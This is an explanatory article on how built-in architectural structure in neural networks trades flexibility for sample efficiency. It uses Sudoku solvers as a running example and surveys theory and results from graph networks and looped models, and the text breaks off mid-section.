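# Built-in structure versus learned flexibility in neural networks: data savings, and failures on rules the designers left out

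## What it means to build structure into a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, the function is run on examples and the weights are adjusted until the outputs match the right answers. Before training, a designer decides which units connect to each other, which weights must stay equal, and what form an answer takes. These choices make up the network's architecture, and they can encode knowledge about the task. Building structure into a network means putting knowledge in the architecture, where training cannot change it, instead of having the network learn it from examples.

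In Sudoku, for example, the solver has to complete a partly filled 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. One way to make a neural Sudoku solver is to feed all 81 cells into a general-purpose network and train it on puzzles with their solutions. Such a network doesn't connect cells in the same row any more closely than other cells, so it has to learn from the solved grids that rows, columns and boxes exist. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) instead builds in which cells may not share a digit, so the network only has to learn how to reason from those restrictions to a solution.

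If the built-in relations hold for the task, the network usually needs fewer examples and often handles cases unlike those it trained on. But if the task also contains a rule the design cannot express, the network fails on that rule even with more examples.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Solved grids don't determine how to solve a new one, because countless functions agree on all the training examples and disagree about the next. One of them is a lookup table that reproduces the training solutions and fills every other grid with 5s. A learner that arrives at something more sensible does so because of its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others before it sees data. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) lists several places where a bias can sit: a prior probability distribution,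 a penalty term during training, or the architecture itself. The paper adds that a bias often trades flexibility for better *sample efficiency*, meaning that the learner needs fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy, and that a bias that doesn't match the task can hurt performance.

The most direct kind of bias limits which functions the learner can represent. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, define a *hypothesis class* as any set of functions from inputs to outputs from which a learning algorithm chooses its prediction rule. Linear regression chooses from the set of straight lines, so it cannot produce a curve even when given a million points along a parabola. A neural network's architecture fixes its class, and training selects one function from it. Enlarging the class improves the best available function but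 makes that function harder to find.

A learner cannot simply follow the data with no bias of its own. By the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s, no learner beats another when performance is averaged over all possible tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a learner that guesses each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on the mornings before. Three mornings allow eight possible histories. Any rule for guessing, such as always "tasty", same as yesterday, or the opposite of yesterday, is right on all three mornings in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one. It makes one mistake in three of the histories and two mistakes in the remaining three. Its average error is therefore one half, the same as guessing by coin flip.

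The same applies to grids, because "all possible tasks" includes every absurd way of assigning solutions to puzzles. A learner loses on these absurd versions whatever it gains on real Sudoku by respecting rows.

Weighting all tasks equally gives weight to absurd ones that nobody needs to solve. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming a random universe in which past examples carry no information about new ones, and they see no reason to assume that. They accept a weaker claim, which doesn't require averaging over tasks, that any rule that maps data alone to conclusions does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. They argue that this is less of a problem for many practical methods, which take both the data and an explicit model of the problem, so the user supplies the bias for each problem. A Sudoku network with the rows and columns built in fits that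 description fairly well.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that short computer programs can describe real datasets from very different fields, but not random ones. On this view, one flexible learner that prefers simple functions can serve many tasks, and the no free lunch theorem doesn't justify tailoring a network to each. That preference is still a bias. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), discussing universal theories of learning, argues that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, including deep neural networks.

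### Sudoku as a graph

Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, an essay about a short hand-written solver, calls each row, column or box a *unit*, and calls the other cells in a cell's units its *peers*. Each cell has 20 peers: eight in its row, eight in its column, and four more in its box. Multiplying 81 cells by 20 peers counts every pair twice, so 81×20/2 = 810 pairs of cells cannot hold the same digit. These directly restricted pairs are exactly a quarter of the grid's 81×80/2 = 3,240 pairs, and the other 2,430 are free to match.

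A *constraint graph* records this kind of information. Its nodes are the unknowns of a problem, and its edges join unknowns that restrict each other. Herzberg and Murty, in *Sudoku Squares and Chromatic Polynomials*, treat Sudoku as the problem of colouring a graph of 81 nodes with nine colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. The graph's 810 edges encode all the rules of Sudoku. They even ensure that every digit appears in each row, because nine cells filled with different digits from 1 to 9 must include each digit once.

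### Four things a designer can fix

The first decision is the wiring, or which parts of the problem interact. Battaglia and colleagues write that in a network that works on a graph, an edge represents the assumption that two things are related, and a missing edge the assumption that they do not influence each other directly. Their example is a solar system in which the designer ignores the pull between moons of different planets. In Sudoku, the designer draws only the 810 edges.

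Networks of this kind usually compute by *message passing*, in which each node repeatedly updates its state from signals that its neighbours send. A cell that holds a 7 signals this to its 20 peers, and each peer strikes 7 from its candidates. If that leaves some peer with a single candidate, it sends out a signal of its own, and so on. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the scheme its general form, with three learned functions: one computes the messages, one updates the nodes, and after a number of rounds a readout function turns the node states into an answer for the whole graph. For moons and planets, Battaglia and colleagues write one round as

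x′ᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where xᵢ is the state of body i, the sum runs over its neighbours j only, g could compute the force that j exerts on i, and f could work out where i goes next. A missing edge blocks direct influence and nothing more. Any two Sudoku cells that are not peers have a peer in common, at the crossing of one's row with the other's column, so two rounds are enough for a signal to get from any cell to any other.

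The formula also assumes that g is the same function for every pair. This is *weight sharing*, the use of the same learned parameters in several places in a network. A Sudoku network with shared weights learns one message function and applies it along all 810 edges, so whatever it learns in the top left corner also applies in the bottom right.

Sharing weights is the usual way to make a network respect a symmetry. More exactly, the network is made *equivariant*, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way, or f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g now stands for the transformation. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a Sudoku puzzle, for example, swaps them in the correct solution too. *Invariance* is the case where the output does not change. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of shifting a cat to the left in a photograph, which should leave the label "cat"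 unchanged but shift a mask that marks the cat's pixels.

Without such a guarantee, the number of cases grows quickly. Battaglia and colleagues consider a general network that has to find the centre of mass of n planets from a list of their properties. The order of the list doesn't affect the answer, but the network isn't built to ignore it, and in the worst case has to learn each of the n! orderings separately, which is 40,320 for eight planets. Similarly, relabelling the digits of one solved Sudoku grid gives 9! = 362,880 valid grids, by Herzberg and Murty's count. Sharing weights across cells makes the network treat two rows of a band alike, for example, but the designer has to share weights across digits too to make the digits 1 and 2 interchangeable.

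*Data augmentation* is the alternative to building a symmetry in. The designer adds transformed copies of the training examples, and the network learns the symmetry from them. For Sudoku, this means taking a solved puzzle, permuting its digits at random, and training on both versions. Augmentation is simple and fast. According to a short comparison in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), equivariance is more principled and less sensitive to shifts in the data, but it takes mathematical work, may not be available for a given transformation, and generally requires more computation when the network runs.

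Designers can also build in conserved quantities, mostly in physics. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of rubber balls connected by springs, where the forces along the springs should sum to zero because each spring pulls its two balls equally hard in opposite directions. A network that predicts the force on each ball separately can learn this only approximately. The designer can instead have the network compute one force per spring, add it to one ball and subtract it from the other. The forces then sum to zero whatever the weights are, so the springs cannot change the total momentum. Conservation is closely related to symmetry. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein quote Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that each differentiable symmetry of a physical system with conservative forces has a corresponding conservation law.

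The designer also decides which outputs are possible. Palm and colleagues' network assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 9 in every cell, so it cannot output 0, 12 or 4.5. It can still put two 7s in one row, because this restriction applies to each cell separately.

Wiring and weight sharing are much older than recent graph networks. Battaglia and colleagues sorted the standard components of neural networks by the relations each one assumes. The dates are from the earliest work they cite for each component.

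| Component | Cited from | What the parts are | Which parts interact | Built-in bias | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 1961 | units | all with all | weak | nothing in particular |
| Convolutional layer | 1980 | grid elements, such as pixels | near neighbours | locality | shifts in space |
| Recurrent layer | 1990 | time steps | each step with the one before | sequence | shifts in time |
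| Graph network | 2005 | nodes | whatever the edges join | chosen by the designer | reordering of nodes and edges |

A convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across an image, suits photographs because nearby pixels tend to be related and a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. It suits Sudoku less well because a filter that reads the 3×3 patch around a cell misses the far end of the row, and at the corner of a box it includes a diagonal neighbour that shares no row, column or box with the cell. Stacking many layers brings the whole row within reach, but the network then has to learn which distant cells matter. In a graph network, the designer chooses which cells to connect, and can choose wrongly.

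### Built-in and soft constraints

Everything in the last few paragraphs except data augmentation is a *built-in constraint*, a restriction fixed by the architecture that no training data can undo. A network with built-in constraints can fail on an *unmodelled constraint*, a rule of the task that the designer did not provide for. For example, some newspapers print a Sudoku variant in which each main diagonal must also contain nine different digits, which adds 54 restricted pairs to the 810. A message-passing network that has only the 810 edges, applies the same functions everywhere and receives no information about a cell's position cannot distinguish a diagonal cell from any other, so its hypothesis class does not contain the function that solves the variant.

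A *soft constraint* is a preference that data can override. The designer can put it in the loss (the number training is meant to reduce), in the initial weights, or in an extra pathway alongside the constrained one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows how to turn a built-in constraint into a soft one. A convolutional network is a fully connected network with most connections removed and many of the remaining weights forced to be equal. The soft version keeps all the connections and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the size of the weights a convolutional network would lack and with the differences between the weights it would share.

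The same method works for the puzzle. The network connects all 3,240 pairs of cells with connections of adjustable strength, and training penalises the strength of the 2,430 connections between cells that are not peers. On ordinary Sudoku, those connections don't reduce the error, so the penalty pushes their strengths towards zero. On the diagonal variant, 54 of them would reduce the error, and with enough examples the reduction outweighs the penalty.

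Data augmentation is also a soft way to build in structure. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks with a probability distribution over their weights, proves that augmentation makes the training objective symmetric. If that objective has a single minimum, the minimum is an equivariant network. But the hypothesis class still includes networks that aren't equivariant, and different data could lead to one of them.

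Wilson goes further and argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since a designer seldom knows that a symmetry or a list of relations is exactly right. Rawski and Heinz, two critics in a debate over language models, doubt that the distinction between hard restrictions and soft preferences makes sense, because every learner has a fixed hypothesis class and is therefore under a hard constraint. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) accepts that premise but replies that in large neural networks, soft preferences within the class affect what the network learns more than the outer limits of the class do. This is plausible for language models, whose classes are so large that the limits hardly exclude anything of interest. It is harder to apply to a small network with 810 edges and a thousand training grids. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein expect built-in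 biases to matter most where data are scarce, and even those who hold that general methods win in the long run assume plenty of data and computing power.

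## How a correct constraint reduces the number of examples needed

Suppose a learner has to judge whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. It receives grids labeled "valid" or "invalid", and each labeled grid rules out the functions in the learner's hypothesis class that disagree with the label. A built-in constraint rules out functions before the first example arrives. If the constraint is correct, it keeps the right function and leaves fewer wrong ones for the examples to rule out.

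### Counting the functions that examples must rule out

Let H be the hypothesis class, assumed finite for now, and let |H| be the number of functions in it. The learner receives m correctly labeled example grids, drawn independently from one source. A function's error is the probability that it mislabels a new grid from that source. The designer chooses an acceptable error ε and an acceptable probability δ that the examples are misleading. The learner may return any function in H that fits all m examples.

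Take one bad function, with an error above ε. It judges a random grid correctly with probability below 1−ε, and all m grids with probability below (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and taking natural logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

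With that many examples, the learner's function has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. The number of examples depends on the size of the class only through ln |H|. If each function is specified by independent yes/no settings, or bits, each extra bit doubles |H| and adds (ln 2)/ε examples, about 69 when ε is 0.01. The derivation also assumes that the true rule is in H. Otherwise, H may contain no function that fits the examples, leaving the learner with nothing to return.

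The following count for Sudoku is an original illustration, not a published result. It sets ε = δ = 0.01, so the learner should, with 99% probability, misjudge at most one grid in a hundred. The source has to mix valid grids with near misses because almost every randomly filled grid is invalid, and a learner could meet the target on random grids by always answering "invalid".

The first learner has only one built-in constraint, that the rules concern pairs of cells. For each of the 3,240 pairs, it has a separate 9×9 table that marks every combination of digits yes or no, and it accepts a grid if all 3,240 combinations in the grid are marked yes. The tables take 3,240×81 = 262,440 bits. Multiplying by ln 2 gives ln|H| ≈ 181,900, so the bound is about 18.2 million examples.

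Now the designer draws the constraint graph and keeps tables only for its 810 edges. Next, the designer has all the edges share one table, in which the cell that comes first in reading order selects the row. Finally, the designer makes the digits interchangeable, which leaves only two settings: whether the two ends of an edge may hold equal digits, and whether they may hold different ones.

| What the designer builds in | Free yes/no settings | Sufficient number of examples |
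|---|---|---|
| Rules concern pairs of cells | 262,440 | about 18.2 million |
| Only the 810 edges matter | 65,610 | about 4.5 million |
| All edges follow the same rule | 81 | about 6,075 |
| The digits are interchangeable | 2 | about 600 |

Specifying the correct edges cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of four, and sharing one table among them cuts it by a further factor of about 750. Of the 600 examples still needed, 461 come from the term ln(1/δ)/ε, which no constraint can reduce.

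These worst-case guarantees cover any source of grids, and even a learner that always picks the worst function consistent with the examples. Real learners need far fewer examples. Suppose a learner starts with every entry at "no" and changes an entry to "yes" when a valid grid uses it. With one shared table, it needs only one valid grid. Each digit occupies every column once, so its column numbers add up to 45. If one digit were to the left of another in all nine rows, its total would be smaller, so every pair of different digits must occur in both orders. With 3,240 separate tables, a valid grid fills in only one entry per table, and the learner needs about 1,400 random valid grids to see every permitted entry with 99% probability. That is far fewer than the guarantee's 18.2 million, but far more than the single grid needed with a shared table. Trained networks can also learn from few examples.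 In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) needed only 100 solved grids to train a network that computes a table for each pair of cells from their positions.

### Splitting a function into a symmetric part and a remainder

The bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a smaller bound for the constrained learner doesn't prove that it does better. Training might steer an unconstrained network towards symmetric functions anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) raise this objection to earlier theory in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, then prove a benefit strictly greater than zero.

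The proof splits any function f into two parts. The first, f̄, is the average obtained by applying f to every transformed copy of an input and undoing the transformation on each output. This part is equivariant. The second, f⊥ = f − f̄, averages to zero under the same procedure. For example, suppose f(x) = x² + x and changing the sign of x should leave the output unchanged. Averaging f(x) and f(−x) gives x², so the remainder is x. If the true function is 3x², the x² part has the right symmetry but the wrong coefficient, and the x part can only add error.

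More precisely, suppose that every input is as likely as its transformed copies. The symmetric part and the remainder are then orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero, and so

E[(y − f(x))²] − E[(y − f̄(x))²] = E[f⊥(x)²],

where y is the true answer plus noise and E is the average over inputs and noise. Breaking the symmetry costs exactly the mean squared size of the remainder. This holds for neural networks as well as for simple formulas. It requires that the true function has the symmetry exactly, that the noise averages to zero and doesn't depend on the input, and that the group of transformations is compact. Finite groups and rotations are compact, but shifts along an infinite line are not.

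How large the remainder is after training is a harder question, and Elesedy and Zaidi answer it for linear regression. The inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers, the true function is linear, and the noise has variance σ². They fit the weights to n examples by least squares and compare the result with its symmetric part. If n is greater than d + 1, the average difference in error for an invariant target is

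σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions in the weights that the symmetry rules out. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all d weights must be equal and dim A is d − 1. If only the sign of the first input doesn't matter, its weight must be zero and dim A is 1. With 81 inputs and 182 examples, knowing that order is irrelevant reduces the error by 0.8σ², while knowing about the one sign reduces it by 0.01σ². With 1,082 examples, the first of these figures drops to 0.08σ². Data can therefore replace a correct constraint, at a price that depends on how much the constraint rules out.

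With fewer than d − 1 examples, the unconstrained regression is worse even without noise, because the data leave some weights undetermined. When the number of examples, n, is close to d, the expected difference is infinite, because the regression can only just fit every noisy example and does so with very large weights.

Averaging a trained network's predictions over all transformed copies of an input therefore cannot raise its expected squared error on an invariant task. But the averaging that produces f̄ happens after training. A network with the symmetry built into its architecture trains differently, and outside linear models the theorem doesn't determine what function it learns.

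### How many examples a symmetry is worth

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, express the benefit as the number of training examples saved. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points, and it penalises functions that fluctuate a lot. It is easier to analyse than a neural network, and some very wide networks behave much like it.

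For an invariant target, they show that the error shrinks in proportion to

(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

As before, n is the number of examples and σ² is the noise variance, while s measures how smooth the target is. M is the space of inputs, and G is the group of transformations. Merging each input with all its transformed copies gives the space M/G, which has volume vol(M/G) and dimension d.

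A finite group with |G| members reduces the space to a piece with 1/|G| of the original volume, as long as each member except the identity moves some inputs. Since volume and n appear only as a ratio, n examples with the constraint are as useful as n × |G| without it. For a task on sets of k objects, where order doesn't matter, the factor is k!. For k×k-pixel images whose labels don't change under shifts with wraparound, it is k², or 1,024 for a 32×32 image.

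Continuous groups also lower the dimension, which changes the exponent. A cloud of ten points in space has 30 coordinates, and ignoring its position and orientation removes six of them. If s is 30, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 5/7, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 25 times as many examples instead of 32.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove a matching lower limit. For any estimation method, kernel-based or not, there is an invariant target on which the error falls no faster than this rate, up to a constant factor. Their proof shows where the group size comes from. Any smooth function on a circle is a weighted sum of a constant term and a sine and a cosine at each frequency. Reflecting the circle across its vertical axis leaves the constant and exactly one of the two waves at each frequency unchanged, so an invariant function contains only those terms. They make up 2 of the 3 terms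 up to frequency 1, and 11 of the 21 up to frequency 10. As higher frequencies are included, the fraction approaches one half, which is one divided by the size of the group.

With few examples, a learner can fit only the slow waves, and the symmetry removes fewer than half of those, so the gain is smaller than the group size |G|. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) had already shown this for finite groups acting on spheres. Invariance always helps there, and the gain increases with the number of examples, approaching |G| only in the limit.

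Group size is therefore a poor guide to the reduction in examples when the hypothesis class is already small. There are 362,880 ways to relabel the digits of a Sudoku grid, but in the count above, making the digits interchangeable reduced the examples only by a factor of about ten, from 6,075 to 600. The theorem also assumes inputs from a smooth, bounded space, a target that is exactly invariant and sufficiently smooth (s greater than d/2), and random noise in the labels, so it doesn't apply directly to Sudoku.

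### Why a flexible network doesn't find the structure by itself

A convolutional network is a restricted fully connected network, so a wide enough fully connected network can represent every rule that a convolutional network can. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the fully connected network can still need many more examples to learn the same rule, because of how it trains.

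In a small example, each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except for one entry, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that entry. A fully connected network starts from independent, normally distributed weights and trains by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Rotating all the inputs, in training and testing alike, leaves the network's predictions the same on average. A prediction can therefore depend on the new input only through its inner products with the training inputs, which measure how far they point in the same direction. After fewer than d/2 examples, the non-zero entry of a new input is, at least half the time, in a position that no example has covered. All the inner products are then zero and the network's predictions are no better than chance, so its overall error is at least a quarter. Although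 the rule is simple, what the network learns about one position doesn't carry over to another.

The main theorem concerns inputs of 2d normally distributed numbers, labeled by whether the sum of the squares of the first d numbers exceeds that of the last d. If a training method's predictions don't change when all inputs are rotated the same way, the number of examples it needs to get below a certain fixed error grows as d². This covers fully connected networks of any depth and width, trained with or without momentum (which carries part of each adjustment over to the next) or a penalty on large weights. Such a method learns every rotated version of the task equally well, so it has to find the right one from the examples. Rotations of d-dimensional space have d(d−1)/2 free angles, which is 499,500 for d = 1,000. For a suitable two-layer convolutional network, the number of examples needed depends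 on the desired accuracy but not on d.

The training methods Adam and AdaGrad adjust the step size separately for each weight, so they are affected by rotating the inputs but not by reordering them. Li and colleagues give a second task for these methods, in which an image is a strip of d pixels, two of them white, and the network has to decide whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any training method unaffected by input order needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter. A convolutional network learns the task perfectly from log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples, or nine examples for δ = 0.01.

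The same is true of a fully connected Sudoku network trained with Adam. If someone scrambled the 81 cells in the same way in every puzzle and solution, the network would learn just as well. Its training therefore doesn't favor the real arrangement of rows and boxes over any scrambled one.

Li and colleagues also compared convolutional and fully connected networks on 32×32 colour images, using both random noise and real photographs. The label depended on which of two colour channels was stronger overall. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer did consistently better than fully connected networks with as many as 10,000 hidden units per layer. However, all these tasks suit convolutional networks well. The theorem proves that large gaps exist for some tasks, but the gap in recognising cats could be much smaller.

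In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) find an even wider gap for modular networks, which have separate parts for separate pieces of a task. For tasks that divide into such pieces in a specific way, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the task's dimension in networks without modules, but doesn't depend on the dimension in modular networks.

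### Matching the steps of a procedure

Sometimes a designer knows not only a problem's symmetries but also a procedure for solving it. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduces the term *algorithmic alignment* to describe how well a network fits such a procedure. A network aligns well if its architecture already supplies the loops and the order of the steps, so that its modules only have to learn the simple steps themselves.

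Their main example is finding the shortest route from a starting point to every other place. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this in rounds:

distance[k][u] = minᵥ { distance[k−1][v] + cost(v, u) }.

The shortest route to place u in at most k steps is the shortest route to some place v in at most k−1 steps, plus the last leg from v to u. Shortest routes can therefore be computed in rounds, adding one step each time. A message-passing network also works in rounds, so its modules only have to learn to add a length and take a minimum, whereas a fully connected network has to learn the whole repeated calculation at once. The comparable step in Sudoku is removing a filled cell's digit from the candidates of the other cells in its row, column and box.

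Formally, suppose a network has n modules and would carry out the procedure if functions f₁ to fₙ replaced them. Let Cᵢ be the number of examples module i needs to learn fᵢ to error ε with failure probability δ. The alignment value is M = n · maxᵢ Cᵢ, and a smaller value means better alignment. Xu and colleagues prove that M examples are enough for the whole network to learn the task with error on the order of ε and failure probability on the order of δ. For the sum of squared differences over all pairs of ℓ objects, their bound for a fully connected network is on the order of ℓ² times their bound for a graph network.

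The proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each with the correct intermediate answers as its labels, whereas ordinary training provides only the final answer. The proof also assumes that small changes in a module's inputs or training data change its output only a little. To test whether the pattern holds under ordinary training, the researchers ran experiments on four kinds of task. They tuned each model until it fitted its training data perfectly, so differences in test accuracy reflect how well the models generalise.

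In one task, networks had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures. A fully connected network reached 9% accuracy, while a Deep Sets model, which applies one module to each object and adds up the results, reached 96%. Sorting the treasures by value beforehand raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 100%, since it only had to subtract the first value from the last. In another task, networks had to identify the colours of the two treasures furthest apart, which requires comparing pairs. Deep Sets dropped to 21%, while graph networks exceeded 90%.

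On a version of the shortest-route problem with unknown costs, only graph networks with at least four rounds generalised well. A network with four rounds reached 94% accuracy, and one with seven reached 95%. Increasing the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the accuracy of the four-round network by 23%, but raised that of Deep Sets, a poorly aligned model, by only 0.2%.

The last task was to decide whether some subset of a set of numbers adds up to zero, a problem with no known fast general algorithm. Graph networks failed, but a network the researchers built to check the sum of every subset reached 98% accuracy. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists later extensions of the idea, including proofs that graph networks align with parallel algorithms and networks with external memory that align better with recursion.

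Xu and colleagues compare finding the best value of M to finding the shortest program that produces a given output, which is generally infeasible. But any reasonably good alignment gives a valid bound, so a designer who knows one workable procedure can use that procedure to get a bound.

### How much knowledge of the structure helps

Designers often know only part of a task's structure. In *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) varied how much of that structure they built into the network. Their tasks consist of smaller functions that feed into one another in a known hierarchy. The networks ranged from a fully connected one with no built-in assumptions about the task to a sparsely connected one with a separate module for each small function, reused wherever that function recurs.

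Patil and colleagues found that reusing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and generalisation, and let modular networks do well with little data. They attribute this to modules specialising in one function and to less duplication. A module used in several places also learns from the examples that pass through all of them.

The Sudoku count supports the same conclusion, since sharing one table reduced the number of examples needed by a far larger factor than drawing the right edges did.

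### Training time, computing cost and false constraints

The finite-class bound applies once a learner has found a function that fits all its examples, and it doesn't include how long the search takes. The right structure can shorten that search even when the number of examples stays the same. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a network trained to take two numbers, x and y, and return x² and y². Across the 1,000 training examples, x varies throughout but y is zero in 99% of cases. Over 100 random starts, the network almost always took at least twice as long to learn its second task as its first. A designer who knows that the two outputs are independent can split the network into two unconnected halves, and the paper treats faster training as a separate benefit of modularity.

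The bounds also leave out the computation needed to run the network. The subset-sum network of Xu and colleagues generalises well because it examines every subset, but each additional number doubles the work. With 20 numbers there are more than a million subsets. If examples are easy to generate, a less aligned network that needs more of them may still use fewer resources overall.

All these guarantees also depend on the constraint being true. Suppose the designer of the grid checker shares one table among all 3,240 pairs of cells instead of the 810 edges. The class still has 81 free settings, and the formula still gives 6,075 examples, the same as for the correct design. But no such table describes Sudoku, so the learner's error remains however many examples it gets. A table that forbids equal digits rejects every grid, because 81 cells cannot all hold different digits, and a table that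 permits two 7s anywhere also permits them in the same row.

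## Wiring a puzzle's relations into the network

The grid checker in the count above only had to evaluate finished grids. A solver has to fill in the empty cells, and a hard puzzle takes a long chain of deductions, so the 810 restricted pairs are only a start. A network with the constraint graph wired in still has to learn what messages to send along the edges and how to use the ones it receives. How well it learns this depends on the training method as much as on the graph.

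### Following a 7 through the recurrent relational network

Palm and colleagues give each of the 81 cells a node, with edges to its 20 peers. A small network turns the cell's given digit (0 if it is empty), its row and its column into a list of numbers xⱼ, the features of node j. The node also has a state hⱼ, another list of numbers, which starts out equal to xⱼ. Each step of the computation then does three things:

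mᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ)

mⱼ = Σᵢ mᵢⱼ

hⱼ ← g(hⱼ, xⱼ, mⱼ)

The function f computes the message from cell i to cell j, the sum adds up the messages from all 20 peers of j, and g computes the new state of j. Both f and g are small neural networks with the same weights for every cell and every step. A last function, r, turns a cell's state into a probability for each digit from 1 to 9.

Suppose the top left cell holds a given 7. In the first step, f computes a message from it to each of its 20 peers. One of these peers is empty, and its other peers already include a 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. All their messages arrive in the same step, so the sum can encode that eight digits are taken, and g can change the cell's state so that r puts nearly all the probability on 9. In the second step, this cell passes the 9 to its own peers.

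The network has to learn this rule in training, by finding weights for which a message from a cell containing 7 lowers the probability of 7 in the receiving cell. In an example that Palm and colleagues print, the trained network rules out the given digits 6 and 4 for the rest of the top row in the first step. Since f also takes the receiving cell's state as input, the message can depend on what information that cell still lacks.

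Training measures the error after every step, not just at the end. For step t, the loss is

lᵗ = −Σᵢ log oᵢᵗ[yᵢ],

where yᵢ is the correct digit for cell i and oᵢᵗ[yᵢ] is the probability the network gives it. The correct digits are the same at every step, which encourages the network to learn a procedure that settles on the solution and stays there. A version with a loss only at the last step was harder to train and did not learn such a procedure.

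Palm and colleagues generated 216,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits and used 180,000 of them for training. After 32 steps, the number used in training, the network solved 94.1% of the test puzzles with 17 givens. A puzzle counted as solved only if all 81 cells were right. Running the same network for 64 steps raised this to 96.6%, then the best result for a trainable solver of this kind.

The row and column features could have let the network treat different parts of the grid differently. To check, Palm and colleagues set these features to zero in the trained network. It still solved 96.7% of the puzzles, so it had learned to work from the edges and the givens alone.

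The network needed the repeated steps as well as the edges. A version that passes messages only once solved none of the 17-given puzzles. Another single-step version, with more than four times as many weights, added up all the cell states and computed the whole solution from the total. It also solved none. Even puzzles with 33 givens took about ten steps. Versions of belief propagation, which passes probabilities between cells by a fixed formula, solved between 53.2% and 92.5% of 17-given puzzles.

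### Looped models without the constraint graph

The recurrent relational network is an early *looped model*, a small network applied many times to its own state to refine an answer. In 2025, looped models became popular again in a form without a constraint graph. Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) along with *Sudoku-Extreme*, a benchmark of hard 9×9 puzzles, usually with 1,000 training puzzles. HRM reads the 81 cells as a sequence and has to learn from the solved grids which cells restrict each other. It consists of two transformers, networks in which each position collects information from all the others. They do this through attention, which uses the contents of the positions to compute how much each one draws on the others. HRM has 27 million parameters and solved 55.0% of the test puzzles.

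*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network. TRM keeps a current answer y and a scratchpad z. In each cycle, it updates z six times, using the puzzle, y and the old z, and then revises y using z. After three cycles, training compares the answer with the solution and adjusts the weights. The model then continues on the same puzzle from where it stopped, for up to 16 such rounds. With 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of 423,000 test puzzles.

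Much of this improvement came from how training traces errors back through the loop. To find how each weight contributed to an error, training normally works backwards through every operation that led to the answer. HRM takes a shortcut and goes back through only the last two of its six updates. TRM runs three cycles and goes back through all seven updates of the last one. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used HRM's shortcut in TRM, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Accuracy also fell, to 79.5%, when the network had four layers and twice as many parameters but made fewer updates per cycle.

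The best score also depended on replacing attention with a fixed-size mixing layer, whose learned weights are tied to grid positions and stay the same for every puzzle. TRM with attention solved 74.7% of Sudoku-Extreme, 13 percentage points less, even though it had 7 million parameters. Attention worked better on larger inputs, such as 30×30 mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. A likely reason is that every Sudoku has the same 810 restricted pairs, which a network can store in position-specific weights, whereas the walls are in different places in each maze.

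TRM also gets some knowledge of Sudoku from its designer, but through data augmentation, with 1,000 shuffled versions of each of the 1,000 training puzzles.

### Combining the graph with the new training methods

In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) report that looped transformers with 800,000 parameters now come close to a perfect score on Sudoku-Extreme. A network can therefore learn the benchmark without the graph. The researchers wanted to know whether adding the graph would allow much smaller models. Their model, TRMP, has nearly the same architecture as the recurrent relational network but uses TRM's training method.

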